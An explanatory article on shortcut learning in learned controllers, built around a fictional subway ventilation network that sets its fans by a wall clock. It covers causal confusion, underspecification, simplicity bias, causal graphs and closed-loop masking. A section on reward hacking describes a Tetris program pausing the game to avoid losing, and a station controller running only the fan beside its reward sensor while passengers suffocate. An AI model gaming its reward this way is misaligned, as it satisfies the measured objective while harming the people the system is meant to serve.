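# Shortcut learning in control systems: controllers that follow an incidental cue instead of the causes that matter

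## The wall-clock example and the basic terms

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning system learns a rule that gives the right answers for the wrong reason. The rule relies on a feature that happens to accompany whatever the right answer depends on, and it fails when the two no longer occur together. Much of the research concerns programs that label images or text. The fault can also make control systems take wrong actions when they steer cars, move robot arms or run a building's machinery.

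The usual example for control systems comes from fiction. A neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers) receives live video from a subway station and runs the ventilation fans. Individual passengers move irregularly, but the rush hours come at the same times every day. One camera happens to have a clock in view, and the network learns to set the fans by the clock. Nobody notices, because the fans speed up when the platforms fill. Then the clock stops during a rush hour, the fans stay slow, and people suffocate.

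A commenter told roughly this story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2017), a thread that JoshTriplett started on Hacker News. The thread was about another cautionary tale, in which a network meant to find tanks learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The commenter thought the subway story came from Peter Watts's "Rifters" novels but could not find it, and someone replied that it was definitely from Rifters, probably the first book.

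That was right. In *Starfish* (1999), the first of the series, a passenger tells the story, with slightly different details, to the pilot of a submersible. The controller is a "smart gel", a slab of cultured nerve tissue, and it runs the London subway with a perfect record until the day it fails to start the fans. It had relied on a digital clock on the wall, whose display matched the arrival of the trains, and not on body heat, motion or carbon dioxide, as everyone had assumed. The pilot recalls that vandals had smashed the clock. In his notes at the end of the book, Watts traces the gels to real laboratory work on wiring neurons into simple logic circuits, but he mentions no real subway accident.

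The story doesn't worry the pilot much. He says another gel has been flying the airship that carries his craft for most of a year and hasn't gone wrong despite plenty of chances, but the London gel had a perfect record too.

Watts made the story up, so it is not evidence, but it is a useful example because four variables are enough to describe it: the crowd size, the carbon dioxide that the crowd breathes out, the clock reading, and the fan speed. The time of day affects both the clock reading and, through people's working hours, the crowd size, so the two move together. But the clock has no effect on the air, and stopping it does not change the crowd size.

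Crowd size and carbon dioxide are therefore causal variables, because the right fan speed depends on them. The clock is a cue, an observable feature that correlates with the causal variables in the training data but does not determine the right action. A controller that relies on the cue has learned a shortcut.

### How a controller learns, and how engineers test it

A controller is a rule that turns observations into actions. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy. A person can be a controller too. One commenter in JoshTriplett's thread described learning, as a new driver, to predict red lights from the pedestrian signals. The signals followed the same pattern all over the city except at one intersection, where the driver stopped at a green light.

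Behaviour cloning is one of two common ways to train a controller. Engineers record an expert and train the controller to predict the expert's actions from the recorded observations. For the station, they might collect a few months of video and the fan speeds that a human operator chose. The training score then measures agreement with the operator, not air quality. A cloned controller may mistake something that merely accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. Researchers call this causal confusion, or causal misidentification.

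Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The controller tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The station's reward could be points for each minute of good air, minus a penalty for electricity use. Either method can produce a controller that follows the clock. As long as the clock is right and the rush hours keep to their times throughout training, following the clock matches the operator's actions and earns the reward.

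Engineers usually check a learned rule with a held-out test. They set aside part of the data, say one day in ten, train the controller on the rest, and score it on the days they set aside. Those days come from the same station in the same months, so they contain the same correlations, and a controller that follows the clock scores well on them too.

The controller can fail under distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations it meets in training and those it meets in use. A broken clock is one example, but the controller can also fail when the clock works. If a football match ends at eleven at night, the controller may run the ventilation fans slowly despite the crowd, because they have always run slowly at that hour.

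The station also differs from a labelling task because it is a closed loop, meaning that the controller's actions change what it observes next. If the fans run too slowly, carbon dioxide builds up, and a controller that responds to carbon dioxide corrects the mistake by speeding them up. The fans don't affect the clock, so a controller that uses only the clock can't correct its mistakes this way. It works as a timer, even if engineers have connected other sensors to it. Control engineers use the term "open-loop control" for acting on a timer or schedule without using measurements of the result.

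The driving literature uses "open-loop" in a different sense. There, "open-loop evaluation" means scoring a policy's predicted actions against recorded ones without letting the policy act. "Replay evaluation" is a less confusing name. A clock-based fan controller would score well on a replay of old station video, because the operator's recorded settings also rise and fall with the rush hours.

To find out which variable a controller uses, somebody has to separate the variables. An intervention test does this by setting one input by hand while leaving the others alone, and checking whether the action changes. Here is what two controllers would do, one going by the clock and one by the crowd:

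| Situation | Clock shows | Platform | Fans, going by the clock | Fans, going by the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning rush | 8:30 | full | fast | fast |
| Ordinary afternoon | 2:30 | nearly empty | slow | slow |
| Afternoon, clock set by hand | 8:30 | nearly empty | fast | slow |
| Morning rush, clock stopped | 2:30 | full | slow | fast |

The training data and the held-out test contain only the cases in the first two rows, and the controllers agree on both. The third row is an intervention test, which takes a minute on a ladder and endangers nobody, and the fourth row is the accident.

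The test works only if someone has thought of the clock as a possible signal. In the novel, everyone had a list of likely signals, and the clock was not on it.

### Stars, moons and the definition of a shortcut

Most later work starts from the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. As an example, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and type of object, its performance fell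 to random guessing because it had learned where the objects were and nothing usable about their shape.

Position here corresponds to the clock, and shape to the crowd. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, concludes that classifying by either one is a valid solution under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. People expect it to because they sort objects by shape themselves.

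The type of network also mattered. Geirhos and colleagues used one in which every pixel has its own connections, which makes position easy to learn. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. So the learner's design affects whether a cue in the data becomes a shortcut.

They then sort decision rules into nested classes. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. Within it are the rules that get the training pictures right, and within those are the rules that also pass a held-out test. The narrowest class, which includes the intended solution, contains the rules that still work when the data change in a systematic way. Shortcuts are rules that pass the held-out test but fail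 after such a change.

At least three rules pass the held-out test in the star-and-moon task: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. Varying the size of the objects would make the pixel-counting rule fail but not affect the position rule, and moving the objects would do the reverse. A test on shifted data can only catch the shortcuts that the shift breaks, so a controller that passes may still rely on another one.

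Which rule counts as intended is, in their words, "clearly in the eye of the beholder". That is fair for stars and moons, where someone might have wanted to detect positions. It is less true of a ventilation system, because people need air whatever the designer had in mind. The causal variable is therefore a matter of fact more often in a control problem than in a labelling problem.

Other learning systems do the same thing. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story that one of them heard from a colleague in the early 1990s. In it, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

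A more formal definition appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on programs that choose which algorithm to run on a given problem. It divides the input of a predictor into a core part and a spurious part and compares how much each reveals about the target, *y*. Two conditions have to hold:

- in training, P(*y* | core, spurious) ≠ P(*y* | core), so the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks;
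- in deployment, P(*y* | core, spurious) = P(*y* | core), so it no longer does.

Shortcut learning then means that the predictor relies on the spurious part. In the subway example, let *y* be the right fan speed, let the core part be whatever the cameras show of the crowd, and let the spurious part be the clock. The cameras miss people behind pillars and people on the train about to pull in. The clock helps to fill that gap during training, but it adds no information once it stops.

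The stars-and-moons example fits the formal definition less well. Shape fully determines the answer in that task, so once the shape is known, position adds no information, even in training. The first condition fails, yet the network still used position. Read strictly, the formal definition covers only cues that bring some real advantage. The looser definition of Geirhos and colleagues requires only that a rule pass the held-out test and fail on shifted data, so it also covers redundant cues that are merely easier to learn. Both kinds of cue matter for controllers. If a designer gives the station perfect people-counters, the clock no longer adds information, but the controller could still use it because it is easier to learn.

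Not every cue in the data becomes a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of programs that classify text, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with a label in the training data from the possibly smaller set that the trained model relies on. Station video would contain many correlated attributes. Besides the clock, these might include the shutters of a newspaper kiosk, the evening lighting and the cleaners' shift, all of which keep regular hours. A researcher could list them from the recordings alone, but would need the trained controller and some form of intervention to find out which ones affect the fans.

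### Overfitting and reward hacking

People often confuse shortcuts with overfitting, as several commenters in JoshTriplett's thread did. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples. For instance, a station controller might associate high fan speed with a man in a yellow raincoat who was on the platform one busy Tuesday. Testing on held-out data exposes this association because it is useless on any other day. A controller that relies on the clock passes the same test. One participant noted that held-out data are highly effective against overfitting but "do nothing about dataset bias", meaning a correlation that runs through the whole collection.

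Another example in the thread is a network for recognising individual whales that had attended to the waves instead of the animals. This isn't quite a shortcut because, as one commenter pointed out, the network scored barely better than guessing on its validation data. Its developer therefore went looking for the reason. A shortcut is harder to find because the network appears to work, so the developer has no reason to look.

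The subway clock hangs in the station where the controller works, so the shortcut can keep giving good results there for years. A participant in the discussion objected that dataset bias usually does no worse than waste people's time, because it tends to become obvious as soon as they apply the system. That holds when the cue is present only in the laboratory.

Reward hacking, the other related term, means that a system collects a high reward by doing something its designers did not want, because the reward fails to express what they did want. Geirhos and colleagues count it as a form of shortcut learning, and cite a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing instead of learning to play. In both cases the system satisfies its training objective as written but does not do what its designers intended. The distinction is still useful for controllers, because reward hacking exploits a flaw in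 the reward, while a controller that has learned a shortcut relies on the wrong cue.

Suppose the engineers reward the station controller for a low reading on a single carbon dioxide sensor, and the sensor hangs next to a fan. The controller may learn to run only that fan. The reading stays low and the reward stays high while people at the far end of the platform struggle to breathe. This can happen without any change in the surroundings, and more training makes it worse. The clock-based controller, by contrast, can have a sound reward. When the clock stops, the air gets bad and a properly measured reward drops. The reward during a failure therefore helps to tell the two problems apart. If it stays high, the reward is wrong and the engineers need a better one. If it drops, the controller has learned the wrong rule and needs different training data, different inputs or a different way of learning.

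Behaviour cloning has no reward to hack, but learning from a bad expert is a comparable problem. If the human operator had always set the fans by the clock, a controller that did the same would have correctly identified the cause of the operator's actions. The passengers would be no safer, even though the controller had no causal confusion.

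## Theory: why training data cannot separate a cause from its companion

A controller with two inputs and two adjustable numbers is enough to show how training produces a shortcut. Suppose the first input is the crowd size *x*, and the correct fan command is *y* = 2*x*. The second input is a cue *v* calculated from the time of day, such as the usual crowd at that time, expressed on a different scale. In every training record, *v* = 3*x*.

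The controller multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so its command is w_x·*x* + w_v·*v*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between this command and the correct one. Because *v* is always 3*x*, the command equals (w_x + 3w_v)·*x*, which is exactly right in every record whenever w_x + 3w_v = 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation. Here are four of them, with a crowd of 10:

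| w_x | w_v | Command with the clock working (*v* = 30) | Command with *v* stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 20 | 2 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 20 | 50 |

All four controllers get a perfect score in training and in a held-out test. The training procedure determines which one the engineers get. The usual procedure, gradient descent, changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The change in a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so w_v always moves three times as far as w_x. If both weights start at zero, w_v stays at three times w_x, and the equation becomes 10w_x = 2. Training ends at (0.2, 0.6). The crowd then contributes 0.2*x* to the command and the cue contributes 1.8*x*, or 90%. When the clock fails and *v* sticks at 0, a crowd of 10 gets a fan command of 2 instead of 20.

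The pair (0.2, 0.6) also has the lowest sum of squared weights of any perfect fit. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the same property of gradient descent to analyse a simple neural network with more weights than training examples.

The 90% figure comes from the scale of *v* and has nothing to do with causation. If the cue were *x*/3 instead of 3*x*, gradient descent would end at (1.8, 0.6), and the cue would supply only 10% of the command.

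*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version of this argument for robots that learn from demonstrations. If some inputs always vary together, a robot can learn the true weights plus any set of weights V whose effects cancel out on the training inputs. In the fan example, the true weights are (2, 0) and V is (−1.8, 0.6), which contributes −1.8*x* + 1.8*x* = 0 as long as the clock works. In the paper's example, a robot learns to pick up a cup. If the cup always stands beside a bowl, the robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl, and it fails when someone takes the bowl away.

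Dai and colleagues conclude that the problem remains no matter how many demonstrations the person gives, which is true if they all repeat the correlation. But a single record of a busy platform with *v* at 0 would make (2, 0) the only perfect fit.

### When the cue is the better instrument

Real people-counters make mistakes. Suppose the controller receives a crowd count with a random error of variance σ², while the cue stays exact. The average squared error of the command is then

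(2 − w_x − 3w_v)² · E[*x*²] + w_x² · σ²

where E[*x*²] is the average squared crowd size. The last term is a penalty for putting any weight on the count. Both terms vanish only at (0, 2/3), so least squares, the method that picks the weights with the smallest squared error, puts all its weight on the cue. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the cue really is the more accurate predictor in all of them. If *v* then sticks at 0, the fans stop altogether, however many people are waiting.

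If both inputs have errors, least squares weights each one in inverse proportion to its error variance. When the count's typical error is twice the cue's, measured on the same scale, the cue gets 80% of the weight in the command.

Judged by the records alone, the controller is then right to use the clock. A human operator with a poor counter and a reliable timetable would do much the same. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), even the statistically best classifier may rely on the shortcut to some degree when two features are correlated, so the paper counts only reliance beyond that level as bias.

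But relying on the clock is right only while its relation to the crowd holds. A controller that uses the count alone, with a weight of 2, has an average squared error of 4σ² whether or not the clock works. A controller that uses the cue alone has no error while the clock works, and an average squared error of 4E[*x*²] when *v* is stuck at 0. If the count is typically off by 1 and the crowd is typically 10, the cue is the better choice only if the clock is out of order less than 1% of the time. The training records contain no broken clocks, so nobody can estimate from them how often the clock fails. Squared error also penalizes running the fans too fast as much as running them too slowly, although only running them too slowly can suffocate people.

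D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, because the best predictor for the training data must use the cue. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous, and they may have used information that was not in the photograph. The ink therefore improved the network's predictions, but it would be missing wherever the network had to make the diagnosis itself. The fan controller with an exact count has a different problem, which they call underspecification, because a perfect rule that ignores the cue exists but the data give no reason to prefer it.

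### Which cues win

A trained controller won't use every cue in its data equally. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

To vary predictiveness and availability independently, the researchers generated data with two hidden features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was at most equally predictive, but they made it more available by multiplying it by a constant. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. In tests with a shortcut that was 85% predictive and multiplied by 64, deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the shortcut.

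Size has a similar effect in pictures. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a standard image network relied too much on whichever feature the larger shape carried. They also trained networks to recognise birds against backgrounds of land or water. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at recognising birds in the wrong surroundings. By this measure, a small clock high on a station wall is not an especially available cue, and the evening lighting may be a likelier one because it changes the whole picture.

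Linear networks, which only multiply and add, showed little availability bias in these experiments. The fan controller is also linear, but it took 90% of its command from the cue. The results differ because Hermann and colleagues let the two features vary partly independently, so their data could determine the weight for each feature, whereas the fan data determine only the combined contribution of the two.

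Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that linear networks can favour a shortcut even without such a perfect match, if most training examples contain it. Their analysis splits what a network learns into components. The remaining error in component *i* shrinks with training time *t* as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is larger for patterns that many examples share. Components that reflect the majority are therefore learned sooner. They also keep more influence after training if the examples within each group vary enough. The theoretical analysis by Hermann and colleagues assumes that this variation is small.

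In the fan example, suppose that *v* is stuck at 0 in one record out of a hundred, with crowds of the usual size. Only the weights (2, 0) now fit every record, but gradient descent corrects the division between the two weights about 1,100 times more slowly than it learns the total, w_x + 3w_v. Engineers who stop training when the average error looks small may stop long before the correction is complete.

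Another influence is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. One of their datasets had 250 features, each enough on its own to give the right answer. One feature needed only a single straight cut to separate the classes, and the other 249 needed several cuts each. The networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling its values reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference.

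The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Several large image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. In a further test, the simple feature was only 95% predictive and the complex ones were 100% predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. So a shortcut can sometimes reduce accuracy even under the training conditions, and an engineer who sees 95% may have no reason to think that 100% was possible.

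These results come from artificial data, and networks may not always rely only on simple features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that the earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that complex features can keep some predictive power when the simple ones work only for particular subgroups. It also cites work that recovered the core features by retraining only a network's last layer. A station controller might therefore contain a usable estimate of the crowd and still set the fans by the clock.

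Whether more data helps depends on what the simple rule gets wrong. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. The total for a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the number of records times the average number of bits needed to correct its prediction for each record. A rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves a hundredth of a bit per record gives a smaller total once there are more than 100,000 records.

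More data can therefore push a learner from a simple shortcut to a more complex and more accurate causal rule. If the shortcut is just as accurate, the learner has no reason to switch, however much data it has. More data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues describe a case in which the most accurate rule uses background details to identify which environment a record came from, then applies correlations specific to that environment. With enough data, the learner adopts this rule, which may fail in a new environment. Their theory treats networks as ideal compressors, which is a simplification, but networks they trained on digits with added colours and watermarks changed features in the predicted order.

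### Equally good scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently under other conditions. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference, much as the fan records determine only w_x + 3w_v. Two pairs of values fitted the early cases equally well but gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

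The same problem occurs in genetics, where neighbouring gene variants often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one affects a trait. In one study, researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using different representatives from the same groups of variants. The predictors did about equally well on British people from the population used for training. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a predictor's accuracy on the British group was almost no guide to its accuracy on the others (rank correlation 0.135).

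Neural networks can differ in this way even when their inputs and training data are identical. The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary scores would have given an engineer almost no help in choosing a copy that handled pixelation well.

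Retraining a controller with several seeds is therefore an easy way to look for underspecification. If the copies produce different outputs on unusual inputs, the training data do not determine what the controller should do there. Matching outputs are less informative, because copies can share the same fault. Every fan controller that starts with weights near zero ends near (0.2, 0.6), so the copies would all produce similar outputs and all fail when the clock stopped.

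### The causal graph

The weights describe what a controller does, but not why the clock and the crowd are correlated. Researchers show that with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the station's graph, arrows run from the time of day to the clock and to the crowd, and from the crowd to the human operator's action. The time of day is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other.

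de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, draw such a graph for behaviour cloning in general. What the expert observes at each moment consists of many variables, and only some of them influence the expert's action. The confounder is the previous observation together with the previous action, because these affect everything the expert observes next. They give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so the light is on in most of the records in which the driver brakes. A cloned controller may learn to brake only when the light is already on.

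The graph lets us distinguish two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Let *a* be the operator's action and *x* now stand for whichever variable we are considering. Then p(*a* | *x*) is how often the operator takes action *a* in the records where the variable has the value *x*, and p(*a* | do(*x*)) is how often the operator would take that action if somebody set the variable to *x* by hand. Setting it by hand removes the arrows that lead into it but leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

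Suppose the station is open 20 hours a day, the platform is full only during the 4 rush hours, and the operator runs the fans fast exactly when the platform is full. When the clock shows a rush hour, the probability that the fans are running fast is 1. If somebody sets the clock to a rush hour at a random moment while the station is open, the probability is 4/20, or 0.2, because the operator ignores the clock. When the platform is full, the probability is 1, whether the crowd arrived as usual or somebody brought it there.

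Behaviour cloning learns p(*a* | *x*) from the records. A controller that has to cope with changed conditions needs p(*a* | do(*x*)), because a change in what it observes is equivalent to someone setting those variables. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, estimating p(*a* | do(*x*)) correctly requires the correct causal graph. With *n* observed variables, each of which may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs, or more than a million for 20 variables. In general, the records alone are not enough to determine which graph is correct. For example, the station records would be the same whether the operator was watching the clock or the crowd.

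Another way to express the goal is as a condition on the finished controller. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, divide a robot's observation into a causal feature *u* and a shortcut feature *v*. When a robot picks something up, *u* might be the object's shape and position and *v* the texture of the background. The ideal policy satisfies

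P(*a* | *u*, *v*) = P(*a* | *u*)

so that once *u* is known, changing *v* makes no difference to the action. The formal definition of shortcut learning in the previous section contains a similar equation, but that one concerns the right answer, whereas this one concerns what the controller does.

With an exact crowd count, the fan controller satisfies the condition only if w_v = 0, and checking this requires an intervention test. When the count is noisy, ignoring the cue worsens the training score, so ordinary training favors controllers that violate the condition.

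### What a robust controller must have learned

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives an intuition for what a controller must have learned if it copes with changed conditions. To control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to account for whatever influences that outcome, whatever influences those things, and so on back through the chain of causes.

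Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this formally in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. If an agent has zero regret under a sufficiently large set of shifts, its choices under those shifts are enough to reconstruct the causal graph, and the probabilities, of everything that influences its utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

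The proof uses the agent's choices to infer the environment's unknown probabilities. A hypothetical experimenter applies one intervention with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*, and varies *p* until the agent's best action changes. Each switching point gives information about the probabilities, and enough switching points determine the whole model.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

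- The agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment. Classifying a picture meets this condition, but running fans does not, because the fans change the air.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that at least some shifts call for different behaviour.
- The agent does well under every mixture of "local interventions" on every variable in the environment. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing it at one value or adding a constant.
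- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one in which a variable affects how much the outcome varies but never its average.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This doesn't weaken the result, because an agent that can cope without this information could ignore it. Their assumption about the agent's effect on the environment matters more for controllers. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result without that assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their version also covers tasks with a sequence of decisions and incomplete observations, which are closer to what controlling a ventilation system involves.

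Control theory has an older result of this kind, the good regulator theorem of 1970. As Richens and Everitt point out, it shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and such a function can be trivial. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every good controller must contain a model of the system it controls, although people often read it that way.

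The newer theorem does not show that a controller with a perfect record has learned the causes, because it requires good performance under interventions on every variable, and a perfect record covers only the conditions the controller has met. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn one if its training data do not identify it, and the fan records, in which *v* is always 3*x*, do not. Even for a robust agent, the theorem shows only that its behaviour contains the causal information, not that engineers would find a recognisable causal graph inside the network.

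A controller can also avoid one particular shortcut with much less than a causal model. If the station has an exact people-counter, the rule *y* = 2*x* is right whatever happens to the timetable, the clock or the passengers' working hours. The best policy then never changes, so the theorem's second assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. The controller needs no information about why crowds form. It only has to use the count and ignore the clock, and engineers who already know that the count is the input that matters can ensure this by disconnecting the clock.

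## Theory: why good performance hides the error

Engineers will disconnect the clock only if they suspect that the controller is following it. But such a controller can pass its held-out test, produce tidy operating logs, complete a long trial without failing, and agree with its monitoring software, each for a different reason.

### Held-out data repeat the correlation

The days that the engineers set aside for testing contain the same correlations as the training days. Setting aside more of them gives a more precise estimate of the controller's error, but only of its error while the clock works.

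If the crowd count is noisy, the clock is the more accurate predictor on those days too, so engineers who choose by held-out score will pick the clock. In one experiment by de Haan and colleagues, the policy with the lower held-out error played the video game Pong worse.

Cloned controllers have a further problem, because the recorded observations contain traces of the expert's actions. Suppose the dashboard light in the braking example appears in the recording one frame after the driver presses the pedal. A controller that brakes whenever the light is on will match the driver in every frame except one when the braking starts and one when it ends, so it gets an excellent score. On the road, no human driver presses the pedal first, so the light stays off and the controller never starts to brake.

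The held-out test could not have revealed the error, however large it was, because the human driver operated the light in every recording. De Haan and colleagues treat the error as a distribution shift that the controller causes. Once the controller chooses the actions, the previous actions and their effects are distributed differently than they were under the expert.

### Good control removes the evidence

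When the controller is running the fans, its operating logs become available too. Let *N* be the number of people on the platform, *F* the fan speed, and *C* the carbon dioxide level in parts per million above the target. A simple model of the air is

*C* = *aN* − *bF*

where each person adds *a* and each unit of fan speed removes *b*. (Real fans dilute the air instead of subtracting a fixed amount, but the argument is the same.) If *a* is 10 and *b* is 5, perfect control means *F* = 2*N*, which is the correct command from the previous section. With 2 people on the platform the fans run at 4, with 10 people they run at 20, and *C* is zero both times.

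In a plot of these logs, fan speed will rise and fall with the clock, but carbon dioxide will show no relation to fan speed or to the size of the crowd. Someone who didn't know how ventilation works might conclude that neither fans nor passengers affect the air. Fan speed would track the clock in the same way whether the controller followed the clock or the crowd.

Economists call this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat. In his newspaper article *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature once a reasonably good one was installed. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had begun to offset changes in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. It held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose from 1988 to 1997, then raised it to 7.5% when velocity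 fell. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout. Someone who compared only money growth and inflation over those years could easily think they were unrelated, although Friedman believed that money growth drives inflation.

Friedman was praising the Fed; the economist Nick Rowe made the statistical point, in a blog post that Washington Monthly quotes at length. In Rowe's version, a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver keep a steady speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the slope change but the speed doesn't, so the passenger concludes that neither affects it.

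*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) measures how complete the masking can be by simulating a controller that keeps a quantity at a target while a random disturbance pushes it around. The controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the remaining error. The output's correlation with the controlled quantity was 0.002, while its correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, even though the disturbance could affect the controller only through the controlled quantity. In the station example, the controlled quantity is carbon dioxide and the disturbance is the crowd.

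Many methods for inferring causes from data assume "faithfulness", roughly that a cause always correlates with its effect. Kennaway argues that such methods can't work on control systems, even with more data, because a control system's purpose is to remove that correlation.

The masking also affects what a cloned controller learns. Suppose the human operator watches only the carbon dioxide meter and corrects the fans the way Kennaway's controller does. The recorded fan speeds then barely correlate with the meter but correlate almost perfectly with the crowd, and therefore with the clock. A network given data from only one moment at a time would learn to use the clock, which the operator never used. A network also given the fan speed's rate of change could learn the real rule, because the meter determines that rate.

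An experiment can get round the masking, but the result looks odd because, as Kennaway notes, a lack of effect when someone deliberately disturbs a controlled quantity suggests a causal connection. Engineers could release some carbon dioxide from a cylinder on a quiet afternoon. If the reading hardly moves, the controller is responding to the air, but if the reading climbs and the fans stay slow, it isn't. Engineers can discover this fault without suspecting the clock, though they would still not know whether the controller was using the clock or a count of the crowd.

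### How much imperfect control helps

All real operators make mistakes, and people disagree about whether those mistakes make the logs informative. In the post, Rowe denies that an unskilled driver solves the problem. The statistician Cosma Shalizi reaches the opposite conclusion in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a short exercise about heating a house. If the heating setting includes some random error, an ordinary regression of indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and the heating setting recovers both effects correctly, given enough data.

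Each is right about a different kind of mistake. Suppose the station's operator always runs the fans 10% too slowly, so that *F* = 1.8*N*. Fan speed is still exactly proportional to the crowd, so no regression can separate their effects. The carbon dioxide excess is now 10*N* − 9*N* = *N*, so the air is worst when the fans are fastest, and a naive reader of the logs might blame the fans. Rowe describes the same reversal for a driver who underestimates hills.

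Now suppose the mistakes are random, with a typical size of 1 unit of fan speed. The crowd varies with a standard deviation of 10 people, and other influences move the carbon dioxide by a typical 5 parts per million. The correlation between fan speed and carbon dioxide is then only −0.035, and a line fitted to those two variables alone would put the fans' effect at about one four-hundredth of its real size. But a regression that also includes the crowd gives the right answer, −5, with a standard error of 0.16 after 1,000 independent records, because the random mistakes work as small experiments.

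This method has two limits. First, if the mistakes are ten times smaller, the engineers need a hundred times as many records for the same precision, so a careful operator's logs are less informative than a sloppy one's. Second, the mistakes have to be unrelated to anything else that affects the air. If an operator speeds up the fans on hearing that a packed train is due, the regression will be biased unless the records include the train.

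Control can also fail because the machinery reaches its limit. Rowe's example is a hill so steep that the car slows down even with the pedal on the floor. On evenings when the station's fans are at full speed, each extra passenger raises the carbon dioxide reading by 10, so the effect of the crowd becomes visible in the logs.

### Identification in closed loop

Control engineers met the same problem when they tried to model factories already under automatic control. They call this system identification, which means estimating how a process responds from records of its inputs and outputs. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, reviewed the early work and gave a two-parameter example that is easy to adapt to the station.

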